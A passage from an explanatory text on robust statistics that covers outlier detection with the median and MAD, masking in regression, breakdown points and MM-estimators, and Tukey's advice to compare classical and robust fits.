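Both false readings can be detected with the median and the MAD. The median of the contaminated readings is still 10.0 and the MAD is still 0.3, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.44. Each false reading is more than 2,000 such standard deviations from the median.

In regression, masking is harder to spot because a false point can pull the line towards itself and end up with a small residual. Loh notes that outliers may be difficult to recognise without a somewhat robust initial estimate. The statistician Stephan Morgenthaler, quoted in *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, a page from a software project, similarly warns that spotting outliers looks easy but is not, especially in complex data such as multiple regression. Hampel reported that the breakdown point also explained why various rules for rejecting outliers had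 performed worse than expected.

This argument supports a high breakdown point for the first fit, which is used to identify suspicious observations. The final estimate can come from a different method, which is why MM-estimators separate the two steps. Tukey's advice, as Huber reports it, is also compatible with this argument. Tukey considered any efficiency between 90% and 100% nearly the same for the user, and recommended running classical and robust methods side by side. When the results differ enough to matter, the analyst should examine the data closely before trusting either.
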